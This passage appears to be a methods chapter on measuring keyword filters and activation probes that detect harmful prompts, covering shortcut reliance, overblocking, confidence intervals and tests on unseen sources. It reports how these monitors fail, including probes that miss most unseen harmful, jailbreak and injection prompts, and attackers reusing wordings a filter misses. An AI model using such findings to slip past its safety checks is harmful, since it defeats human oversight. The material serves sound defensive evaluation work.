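Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used several of these checks to test whether probes detect harm or only surface patterns. Their probes used a language model's internal activity at the last token of a prompt. For comparison, they trained Naive Bayes classifiers on single words and on sequences of two or three words. Each training set combined a public dataset of harmful prompts with a public dataset of harmless ones, and they held out 20% of the texts for testing.

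Naive Bayes correctly classified between 84% and 100% of the held-out texts, and more than 95% for most combinations of datasets. The probes scored above 98%. All the later experiments concern only the probes.

| Test | Naive Bayes accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts from the training datasets | 84–100% | above 98% |
| Harmful prompts from two unseen datasets | not tested | 0–43% |
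| Harmless prompts from an unseen dataset | not tested | 79–95% |
| Harmful prompts "cleaned" of their harm | not tested | 8–37% |
| Cleaned prompts after paraphrasing | not tested | 83–100% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words (XSTest) | not tested | 20–60% |

On the unseen harmful datasets, accuracy is the same as recall, because every prompt is harmful. The probes missed most of these prompts and passed most of the unseen harmless ones. A program that never flags anything would score 0% on the harmful datasets and 100% on the harmless ones, and some probes came close to that. Larger language models did not help. The probe on a 27-billion-parameter model caught none of the prompts in one harmful dataset.

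To make the cleaned prompts, the team had GPT-4o replace harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes were responding to the way people phrase instructions.

They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts, and the probes passed 83% to 100% of them. The team takes this as confirmation that phrasing was the cause. The evidence is weaker than that, because the probes also passed most of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets and may pass nearly anything that differs from their harmful training examples. Rewording the original harmful prompts too would help to settle the question. If the probes passed those as well, they would be recognising little more than familiar phrasing.

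The probes responded to words as well as phrasing. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Three of the language models, when asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly, so they could recognise ordinary harmful prompts that the probes missed. However, those datasets did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the result does not show that asking a model solves the harder cases.

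The Naive Bayes score is the most useful result for the owner of a keyword filter. It shows that word counts are enough to do very well on these datasets, so a high score on them is no evidence that a classifier uses anything else. It does not prove that the probes used the same words, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. Tsatsos's results on XSTest suggest that some probes pick up more than words.

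A word-based model is therefore worth training even when the developer plans to use a more expensive model. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, compared a fine-tuned language model with logistic regression on TF-IDF values. Averaged over categories, the language model scored 0.911 and logistic regression 0.868. On outside data, the scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462. The report calls the task "largely lexical", meaning that words alone are enough for most of it.

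### Removing the influence of shortcuts

Tasawong and colleagues also examined how keywords affect performance on ordinary benchmarks. They tested six language-model safeguards on six public sets of prompts, then looked more closely at WildGuard, whose training data is public. WildGuard averaged 93.6% recall, the highest of the six, and 69.2% precision.

WildGuard raised few false alarms when the harmless prompts used words like those in its training data. In its harmless training prompts, 33.0% of the words were associated with the harmless label and 16.5% with the harmful one. The harmless prompts in XSTest had a similar mix, 29.4% and 13.2%, and WildGuard's precision there was 98.4%. In OR-Bench's harmless prompts, only 14.6% of the words were associated with the harmless label and 29.8% with the harmful one, and precision was 39.9%. The benchmarks' different base rates also affect precision,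 but they do not explain the gap, because the figures imply that WildGuard flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and roughly three quarters of those in OR-Bench.

The harmful prompts in XSTest complicate this explanation. Their words looked even more harmless than those in the harmless training prompts, with 36.2% associated with the harmless label and 13.5% with the harmful one. A filter that relied only on these words would have missed most of the prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. It evidently uses other information as well as keywords.

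The team next tried to subtract the influence of the keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and scored the shuffled version. They then corrected the original score:

corrected score = original score − α × λ × score of the shuffled prompt

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with a given label. The team corrected for each label's words separately.

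| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 0.796 |
| Harmful-associated words, α = 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 0.808 |
| Harmful-associated words, α = 1 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 0.802 |
| Harmless-associated words, α = 1 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 0.772 |

Reducing the influence of the alarming words prevented some false alarms but made WildGuard miss more harmful prompts. Reducing the influence of the reassuring words had the opposite effect. The best F1 was only 0.012 above the original. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that removing shortcuts is not enough, and that training also has to encourage the classifier to use meaning and intent.

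A filter that counts single words gains even less from this correction. Shuffling the words does not change its score, so the subtraction only shrinks the original score and leaves no other evidence to replace the keywords.

### Overblocking

False alarms are often the first sign that a filter relies too much on words, because people who are wrongly blocked complain. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. This kind of error became known as the Scunthorpe problem.

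Matching whole words prevents that error, but it does not help when a harmless text uses the listed word itself. In 2006, a filter blocked a Manchester man's emails to the council about a planning application because he had written "erection", meaning a building. In 2020, the online platform for a palaeontology conference blocked the word "bone". An operator can add exceptions for such cases, but usually only after the filter has blocked a harmless message.

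Early filters for training data caused similar damage on a larger scale. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes how word lists removed harmless web pages that used the listed words in academic or explanatory writing. The lists also removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities, and missed hateful pages that contained no listed word. Both kinds of error came from relying on the listed words, but people are likely to complain only about the false alarms.

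Ngo and colleagues also trained two small language models, one on unfiltered web text and one on text filtered with a word list. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 49.0% and the filtered model 46.2%. The gap barely changed when the team dropped test passages that contained listed words, so the list had apparently also removed text that was useful for learning ordinary language.

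The team's alternative, which used a language model to judge whether a page was likely to lead on to a hateful statement, had a similar weakness. Pages that discussed or argued against hateful views made up 5.9% of the pages it marked for removal and 0.8% of those it marked to keep. Pages that criticise a view use much of the same language as pages that promote it.

### When topic words are the right signal

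A defender of keyword filters could reply that a filter meant to catch a topic should respond to the topic's words. If the owner wants to remove everything about beekeeping, the filter should respond to words like "hive". It is then right to flag a museum notice about an antique bee smoker, and a contrast pair of that notice and a manual is not a fair test.

This defence works when the owner wants to remove the whole topic, including its harmless texts. That is more plausible for training data than for a running service, where the right decision depends on what the user wants to do.

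The words must also refer to the topic in most texts the filter processes. The question about a smoker with hives has nothing to do with beekeeping, so flagging it is a mistake under either definition. Contrast pairs in which the same words refer to different topics are therefore a fair test of any filter, while pairs that differ only in purpose are fair only for filters meant to judge purpose.

For a keyword-based classifier to catch hazardous texts, they must also be hard to write without the keywords. This is more plausible for a substance with one common name than for a procedure that someone can describe in plain language, such as puffing smoke under the lid.

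Finally, the defence justifies giving weight only to words that belong to the topic, not to question marks or "your". To find out how much the filter depends on these other features, the developer can retrain the model with only the topic words in its vocabulary. If recall and precision on texts from several sources hardly change, the original filter relied mostly on topic words. A large drop means that part of the original score came from the style or source of the texts.

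An owner who adopts this defence after a filter has failed on contrast pairs also has to relabel the test set, because warnings, museum notices and history pages about the topic now count as positives. Precision will probably rise, but recall may fall, since the original term list was not designed to catch many of the new positives.

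## What a small test set can and cannot show

If the beekeeping filter flags all 50 hazardous texts in a test set, its measured recall is 100%. Its true recall could still be lower, because another 50 texts from the same source might include some it misses. A filter that misses 5.8% of hazardous texts would still catch 50 out of 50 about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of 5.8%.

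This figure comes from the chance of catching every text. If the filter misses a share m of hazardous texts, it catches all n texts in a random sample with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 ÷ n, which is 6% for 50 texts. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that never occurred in trials.

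### Intervals for recall

Most tests find some misses, so the developer needs a more general method. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many random samples, produces a range containing the true value about 95% of the time. The textbook version for a proportion, known as the Wald interval, is

p ± z √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of hazardous texts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p is 100%, the interval has no width, which would mean that 50 correct answers prove the filter perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the estimate towards 50%, as if the test had included about four extra texts, two caught and two missed:

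[np + z²/2 ± z √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a possible recall value if, at that recall, either the probability of a result at least as high as the measured one or the probability of a result at least as low is below 2.5%.

| Hazardous texts caught | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 92.9–100% | 92.9–100% |
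| 98 of 100 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.8% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 97.1–98.9% | 96.9–98.7% | 96.9–98.8% |

For a filter that catches 50 of 50 test items, the table gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the miss rate instead of 5.8%. The table's intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, while the 5.8% limit allows a 5% chance that the true miss rate is higher and has no lower limit. Either is acceptable if the developer chooses before seeing the result.

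Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of text classifiers with known performance. With fewer than 50 texts and high true recall, the Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 items the Wald interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, short of the nominal 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval over the exact one, which is wider than necessary. In practice the two are similar, and choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the Wald interval.

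F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple proportion. Developers often use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test results, with repetition, and records how much the score varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises strongly against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items because the intervals are usually too narrow. Anglin corrects for this by adding one imaginary text to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before drawing the samples. In simulations where 10% of the texts were positive, this brought the F1 intervals to about 95% coverage under almost all conditions.

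### How many texts a test needs

A developer who expects recall near 95% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points needs about

n = z² p(1 − p) ÷ d² = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

texts, where d is the margin. All 456 must be hazardous, since harmless texts contain no information about recall. If the test set is 10% hazardous, it needs about 4,560 texts in total. If the developer samples a stream in which one text in 1,000 is hazardous, someone has to label about 456,000.

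The number of hazardous texts needed also depends on the recall you expect. If recall turns out to be 90%, the same 2-point margin takes about 864 texts. Halving the margin takes four times as many, so measuring a recall of 95% to within 1 point needs about 1,825. Anglin gives similar figures for a method close to Wilson's, with 93 positive texts needed for a margin of 5 points at 95% recall and 314 for 2.5 points.

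Few developers can find 456 hazardous texts by reading random samples from a stream, so they usually collect hazardous and harmless texts separately. This works for measuring recall and the false positive rate, because each depends on only one of the two groups, but not for measuring precision, which changes with the ratio of hazardous to harmless texts.

### Precision at the real base rate

The developer can calculate the precision to expect in use from three numbers:

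precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A filter with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.025), or 95%, on a test set where half the texts are hazardous. In a real stream where one text in 1,000 is hazardous, the same filter's precision is 0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.04995), or 1.9%, so about 51 of every 52 texts it flags are harmless.

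At low base rates, nearly all the uncertainty about precision comes from the false positive rate. If the developer's 5% false positive rate came from 25 false alarms on 500 harmless texts, its Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 7.3%. Precision in the stream could then be from 1.3% to 2.8%, even if recall is exactly 98%.

Harmless texts are easy to collect, so test sets should contain many more of them than they usually do. At this base rate, half of the flagged texts will be hazardous only if the false positive rate is just under 0.1%. By the rule of three, a developer has to test about 3,000 harmless texts without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low. With only 100 harmless texts, the developer could not distinguish such a filter from one with a 3% false positive rate, whose precision would be about 3%.

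### Estimating misses

A separately collected set of hazardous texts may not resemble those in the real stream, so the developer may want to measure recall in the stream itself. This is much harder than measuring precision, because the misses are scattered among all the texts that the filter passed. In a million texts with 1,000 hazardous ones, the filter with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate gives these results:

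| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 49,950 | 50,930 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 949,050 | 949,070 |

If the developer reads 1,000 unflagged texts chosen at random, there is a 98% chance that none of them is hazardous. That result would still be compatible with a hazard rate of about 0.3%, or about 2,840 missed texts among the 949,070 unflagged ones. Recall could then be as low as 980 ÷ (980 + 2,840), or about 26%.

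Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence. They use the term elusion for the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). The filter's elusion is 20 ÷ 949,070, or 0.002%. An elusion of 0.3% also looks tiny, but at this base rate the gap between the two figures is the difference between a very good filter and a poor one. For this reason, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that the margin of error should be set relative to the proportion.

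The rarer an event is, the more labels it takes to estimate its rate within a given relative margin. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% of its value takes 865 random labels if the rate is 10% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. For the 20 missed texts in the example, the same formula gives about 4.6 million, nearly five times the number of unflagged texts. The formula assumes a pool much larger than the sample, which isn't the case here, and in practice the developer would have to read most of the unflagged texts.

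The developer could instead try to show that recall is at least 90%, a more modest goal that allows about 109 misses. This would require reading about 26,000 unflagged texts and finding nothing hazardous. Even this good filter would fail the test more than 40% of the time, because the sample would include at least one of the 20 hazardous texts it missed.

These calculations also treat the number of hazardous texts among the flagged ones, 980, as known, but in reality the developer has to estimate it too. A random sample of 1,000 flagged texts would contain about 19 hazardous ones, which implies a total of roughly 620 to 1,500 among all flagged texts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how to estimate recall by sampling both the flagged and unflagged texts, and notes that the estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of uncertain quantities.

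Labelling mistakes can distort the results more than chance does. If a reader wrongly marks one harmless text in 1,000 as hazardous, the unflagged pile will seem to contain about 950 misses on top of the 20 real ones. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are few of them.

### Sampling by score band

The developer can use the same number of labels more efficiently by sorting the unflagged texts into bands by how suspicious they look, then sampling each band separately. The estimated share of hazardous texts in the whole pile is

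p = (N₁ ÷ N) p₁ + (N₂ ÷ N) p₂ + …

where N is the size of the pile, N₁ is the number of texts in the first band and p₁ is the hazardous share of the sample from that band. Labels are most useful in bands that are large and mixed. The best number of labels for a band is proportional to N₁ √(p₁(1 − p₁)), so a band where almost everything is harmless needs few labels for its size. Since nobody knows these shares in advance, Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in every band.

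They tested the method on a keyword filter of their own, which removed any online comment containing one of the ten words most strongly associated with toxic comments. On about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic, the filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Of the comments it passed, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating that 4.1% took up to 50% fewer labels with banding. On six Reddit forums, where Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks moderators had left up, banding took 15% to 42% fewer labels.

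The scores used to form the bands must come from something other than the keyword filter, which would put an instruction without any of its terms, such as "Puff smoke under the lid", in the lowest and largest band. Wei and colleagues scored the comments with a small language model. Poor scores make the method less efficient but do not bias the estimate if the developer samples at random within each band and the human labels are right.

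Banding helps much less when misses are as rare as in the million-text example. Suppose a language model ranks the unflagged texts so well that the top 10,000 contain 18 of the 20 misses. The developer reads all 10,000 and finds the 18, then reads 1,000 of the remaining 939,070 and finds none. The best estimate of recall is 98%, which is correct, but the lower limit is still about 26%, because there could be up to about 2,800 misses in the lowest band even if a sample of 1,000 contains none.

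The usual variance formula adds up one term per band, each with a factor of p₁(1 − p₁), so a band where the sample finds nothing contributes no uncertainty, just as in the Wald interval. A developer who reports a narrow interval from this formula is assuming that the lowest band is almost empty. That may be reasonable if the scores come from a good classifier whose weaknesses differ from the filter's, but it is much less reasonable if both tend to miss the same kind of text.

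*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) replaces fixed bands with sampling probabilities that change as labels come in, favouring the texts that would improve the estimate most. This can need fewer labels than fixed bands, but it depends on a model of which texts are likely to be hazardous.

Another option is to have a language model label the whole pile. Arawjo warns against treating these labels as human labels, because a model can err consistently in one direction, and a larger sample does not reduce that bias. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which compares the model's labels with human ones on a random subset and adjusts the result for the average difference. But if misses are very rare, the subset will probably contain none of the texts that the model wrongly cleared, so the correction cannot account for them.

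### Near-copies and the effective sample size

All these formulas treat each text as a separate piece of evidence. If the 50 hazardous beekeeping texts are ten instructions, each posted on five websites with small changes, a filter that catches one copy will almost certainly catch the other four. The test then contains ten pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 5.8% to 26%.

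Texts by the same author or from the same template are usually similar without being copies. The standard correction is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + ρ(B − 1))

where B is the average number of texts per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. When ρ is 0, the texts in a group are no more alike than any others, and the effective size is n. When ρ is 1, every text in a group gets the same result, and the effective size is the number of groups. With ρ at 0.5, the 50 texts count as about 17, and the upper limit is 16%.

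Even weak similarity between texts by the same author matters when each author wrote many of them. Anglin simulated authors who each wrote about 30 texts, with ρ at about 0.1. In such a test, 600 texts by 20 authors count as about 154 independent texts. Anglin recommends a second correction for the small number of authors, which lowers this to about 135. The developer then uses the corrected number in place of n in the Wilson formula. The second correction was tested on a close relative of the Wilson interval. With 20 authors, it raised the share of intervals containing the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%.

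The developer normally estimates ρ by comparing how much results vary within groups and between them, but this is impossible if the filter catches every text, because the results don't vary. The safest course is then to assume that ρ is 1 and count each family of near-copies once.

Near-copies cause a separate problem when some are in the training data and others in the test set, because the classifier can then score well by recognising texts it has effectively seen. Anglin advises putting all of an author's texts on the same side of the split if the classifier will later process texts by new authors. The same advice applies to families of near-copies.

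### Comparing two filters on the same texts

Suppose a blocklist catches 96 of 100 hazardous texts and a bag-of-words model catches 89 of the same 100. The test may still show a difference between the two filters even though their Wilson intervals, 90.2–98.4% and 81.4–93.7%, overlap. Comparing the intervals ignores the fact that both filters processed the same texts, and that the same ones were probably easy for both.

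| | Model catches | Model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist catches | 87 | 9 |
| Blocklist misses | 2 | 2 |

The filters agree on 89 texts, so only the 11 on which they disagree help to show which is better. Of these, 9 favour the blocklist. If the filters had equal recall, each of the 11 would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test gives the probability that 11 such texts would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2. It is 6.5%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

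This exact version of the test is too cautious for small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split:

mid-p = 2 × P(X ≤ 2) − P(X = 2)

Here X is the number of heads in 11 fair tosses, and the mid-p value is 3.9%. Fagerland and colleagues tested the exact and mid-p versions in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in at most 5% of cases. The exact version found one in only 2.0% of cases on average, while mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

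Arawjo also recommends mid-p for small tests, along with the Bonett-Price interval for the size of the difference. In this example the interval runs from 0.1 to 13.7 percentage points, so the blocklist probably has higher recall, but its advantage could be negligible. The developer also has to compare false alarms on the harmless texts in the same way, since a filter can gain recall simply by flagging more texts.

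The number of disagreements also determines how small a difference a test can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, uses the approximation

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 √(share of disagreements ÷ n)

for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. Two of the audited systems disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the test could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more. If they had disagreed on 10 questions, the figure would have been 4.4 points. Two versions of a blocklist that differ by a few terms will disagree rarely, so even a modest test set can show whether the change helped.

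### Tuning on the test set

A confidence interval is valid only if the filter was final before the developer saw the test results. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 94% and independent errors. Any one version has a 4.5% chance of catching all 50 hazardous texts in the test, but the chance that at least one version catches them all is about 60%. A developer who picks that version and reports an upper limit of 5.8% on its miss rate is wrong, because every version misses 6%. Real versions share many of their errors, so the chance of a perfect score among 20 versions is lower than 60%, but still higher than for a single version.

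Repeatedly checking the same sample causes a similar bias. In a legal review, the team may keep reading documents until a labelled sample shows that it has found, say, half of the relevant ones. Lewis and colleagues show that the true share is then lower on average, because the team stops as soon as chance lifts the sample's share to the target. With ten relevant documents in the sample, the true share averages about 45% instead of 50%. The researchers do not object to a sample that the team uses only for the final report.

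The strongest form of tuning is to read the texts the filter missed and add their words to the list. After enough rounds, the filter will catch all of these texts even if its recall on other texts is low, so the binomial formula no longer applies. To avoid this, the developer can set aside some of the labelled texts before writing the first term and test the filter on them only once. If the results lead to further changes, the next test needs new texts.

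*Alignment Pretraining* wrote its blocklist to catch all 230 relevant documents in a set of 529, and measured recall on the same set. The blocklist targeted writing about AI, not weapons, but the statistics are the same. The final list flagged 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage, within its 10% limit.

The team designed the list to catch all 230 documents, so its success shows mainly that such a list can exist within the 10% limit. The list has 685 terms in nine groups, about three terms per document, which leaves plenty of room to fit those particular documents. If the team had finished the list first and then caught 230 of 230 new, randomly chosen documents, they could have claimed a recall of at least 98.7% with 95% confidence.

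The choice of documents weakens the figure further. The team took them mainly from web pages containing science-fiction terms, the discussion site LessWrong and a collection of AI safety writing. A keyword list that includes science-fiction terms will do well on pages selected for containing them. Articles from one community also share vocabulary and sometimes authors, so even an untouched sample of 230 would have had an effective size below 230.

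None of this undermines the paper's main experiment. The team says the method is probably unsuitable for production. To get a recall figure from the same material, a filter's owner could have held back 100 of the 230 documents for testing. If the filter had caught all 100, the owner could have claimed a miss rate of at most 3.0% for documents from those sources, a weaker claim than 1.3% but one the test could support.

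### Other sources and opponents

Even a large, untouched and varied test set supports conclusions only about texts like those in it. If a filter catches 980 of 1,000 hazardous texts from beekeeping forums, the Wilson interval for its recall is 96.9–98.7%. Its recall on lecture transcripts could still be 40%, and testing it on another 10,000 forum posts would only narrow the interval for forum posts. Wang and colleagues found a gap between their probes' results on familiar and unfamiliar datasets that was too wide for sampling error to explain.

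Recall on a test set also doesn't predict how well the filter will stop someone who is trying to get past it. A recall of 98% means that the filter misses 2% of dangerous texts drawn at random from the test's source, but such a person does not choose wordings at random. Once they find a wording the filter misses, they can use it every time.

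## Testing on sources the classifier has not seen

A developer can directly measure how a beekeeping filter tested on forum posts performs on lecture transcripts by labelling some transcripts and running the filter on them. A developer who already has labelled texts from several sources can also run a leave-one-dataset-out test, which means building the filter on all the sources but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each source.

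### Planning the test

It helps to begin with a list of the ways in which the texts in use may differ from the labelled ones.

| Difference | Beekeeping example | Likely effect on a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | A lecturer holds up a frame and calls it "this one" | Fewer listed terms per page |
| Period | A manual from 1850 about straw skeps | Old names that nobody put on the list |
| Language | A manual in Polish | Almost no matches |
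| Length | A one-line answer, or a 300-page almanac | Too few matches, or accidental ones |
| Expertise | A beginner writes "the box the bees live in" | Plain words instead of specialised ones |

The developer then looks for at least one source for each difference the filter is likely to encounter, and keeps all of that source in either the training set or the test set. Dividing forum posts at random between the two sets would put the same authors and abbreviations in both.

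In each round, the developer has to redo everything that depends on the texts, including the term list, the idf values and the threshold. If some blocklist terms came from the forum, the forum is not an unseen source for that list, even if its posts were not used to set the threshold.

Near-copies and rewritten versions of a text must stay on the same side of the split as the original. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that after an ordinary random split of a popular collection of genuine and fake news articles, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and avoided this problem by keeping all versions of a paper in the same split.

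Recall and the false positive rate are better for comparing sources than precision or F1, which also change with the share of hazardous texts. When Verma tested a classifier for fake articles on unfamiliar topics, its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. After Verma resampled the articles to restore the original share, F1 was 0.94, so the lower share of fake articles accounted for most of the drop.

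The results should include the score on the worst source alongside the average. If a filter has a recall of 97% on four sources and 45% on a fifth, its average is about 87%, which doesn't reflect its recall on any of them. An owner who expects many texts like those in the fifth source needs to know the 45% figure.

### Fomin's test of prompt classifiers

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on classifiers for malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts were plain harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Others were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model processes. The harmless datasets included business emails and ordinary questions.

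The main classifiers were probes, trained with logistic regression on a language model's internal activity. Fomin first used cross-validation, which divides the mixed collection into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, and got an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on whole datasets left out of training, the AUC was 0.912. At that level, the probe ranks the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious in 88 of 1,000 random pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, compared with 4 under cross-validation. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

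The figure of 0.912 may exaggerate how much ranking ability the probes lost. It pools scores from a different classifier for each left-out dataset, and the best threshold varied widely between them. Accuracy at a fixed threshold avoids the pooling problem, and it also fell. Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allowed a comparison for each:

| Dataset | Accuracy when the training data includes the dataset | Accuracy when it does not | Gap in points |
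|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (attempts to override instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

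The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Even so, the familiar-source scores were a poor guide to which datasets would show large drops. Mosscap had the highest score and lost 20 points, while SafeGuard scored slightly lower and lost almost nothing.

Average accuracy over all the left-out datasets was 81.8%. The probe did worst on HarmBench, where it caught only 42.8% of requests, compared with 90.8% on AdvBench. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a developer who knew only that users would send harmful requests could not have known which rate to expect.

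When Fomin left out both of these datasets at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on each had helped the probe classify the other. Related sources should therefore be left out together if the filter will face an entirely new kind of text. The source that is hardest to classify can also vary between classifiers. The probe on one language model caught 98.9% of a set of prompt injections, while the probe on another caught none of the same prompt injections.

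Fomin's explanation starts with the fact that six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the dataset. The datasets were easy to recognise, as a separate classifier identified the right one 89.1% of the time from the model's activity, and 96.6% of the time when Fomin first translated that activity into features that are easier to interpret.

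Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Removing the directions in the model's activity that best identified the datasets gave the worst result. It raised accuracy on one set of prompt injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on another by 34.4, which suggests that some of the same information identifies both the dataset and the attack. Switching off 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

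### From probes to word counts

Fomin did not test word counts, so the gap for a keyword filter may be a different size, but there is the same reason to expect one. Word counts can reveal which dataset a text came from through email headers, a club's name or a favourite phrase. Wang and colleagues found that Naive Bayes came close to probes on familiar datasets.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing classifiers that look for malicious "skills", packages of instructions that people can add to an AI agent. For one of these, a linear classifier using TF-IDF values, the researchers left out each of the four sources that contained both malicious and harmless skills.

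| Source left out | Malicious / harmless skills | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 / 45 | 67.4% | 93.3% |
| B | 2,783 / 1,643 | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| C | 21 / 455 | 95.2% | 63.3% |
| D | 90 / 90 | 100% | 50.0% |

On source A, the classifier flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones, so reversing its verdicts would have improved it. Source C had the lowest F1 averaged over both labels (0.329), although the classifier caught 20 of its 21 malicious skills. Reporting only F1 would have hidden the difference between these two failures. Recall alone would have made the filter look good on three of the four sources, even though it flagged at least half of the harmless skills on every one.

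Verma's word-based classifiers also relied heavily on the source. The genuine articles all came from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that used only each article's subject label was right every time, because the two groups shared no labels. Removing these labels, duplicate articles and the agency's name lowered F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. Also deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it to 0.93. F1 stayed high because the classifiers could still use house style, which was spread over too many words to delete.

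Results varied widely with the kind of unfamiliar text. On articles from a different period, the best word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.999, the same as on a random split. The agency's style had not changed in that time, so the classifier could still use it as a shortcut. The AUC was 0.987 on unfamiliar topics and 0.56, barely better than chance, on a separate collection of short political claims. A developer who had tested only on a different period would have concluded that the classifier was safe to use elsewhere.

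To check whether a filter could be recognising sources instead of dangerous content, a developer can train a bag-of-words model to predict which source a harmless text came from. If the model is nearly always right, the filter's high score on a random split may be misleading. This result doesn't prove that the filter uses information about the source, and the sources may be easy to tell apart simply because they cover different topics.

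Word weights learned from one source sometimes work fairly well on another. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) trained classifiers on construction accident reports to recognise the role that each passage plays in the account, then tested them on reports from metalworking, from chemicals and plastics, and from a single company. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values averaged 75.0% balanced accuracy (the mean of the recall for each category). Workers in different industries probably describe a fall or an injury in similar words, even though their machines have different names.

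### The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues added the rewritten papers to their labelled texts and also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages. They then scored their blocklist with and without these web pages.

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and their rewrites | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| The same with web pages added | 98.21% | 44.02% |

The slight apparent rise in recall on web pages is unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues took all the web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them.

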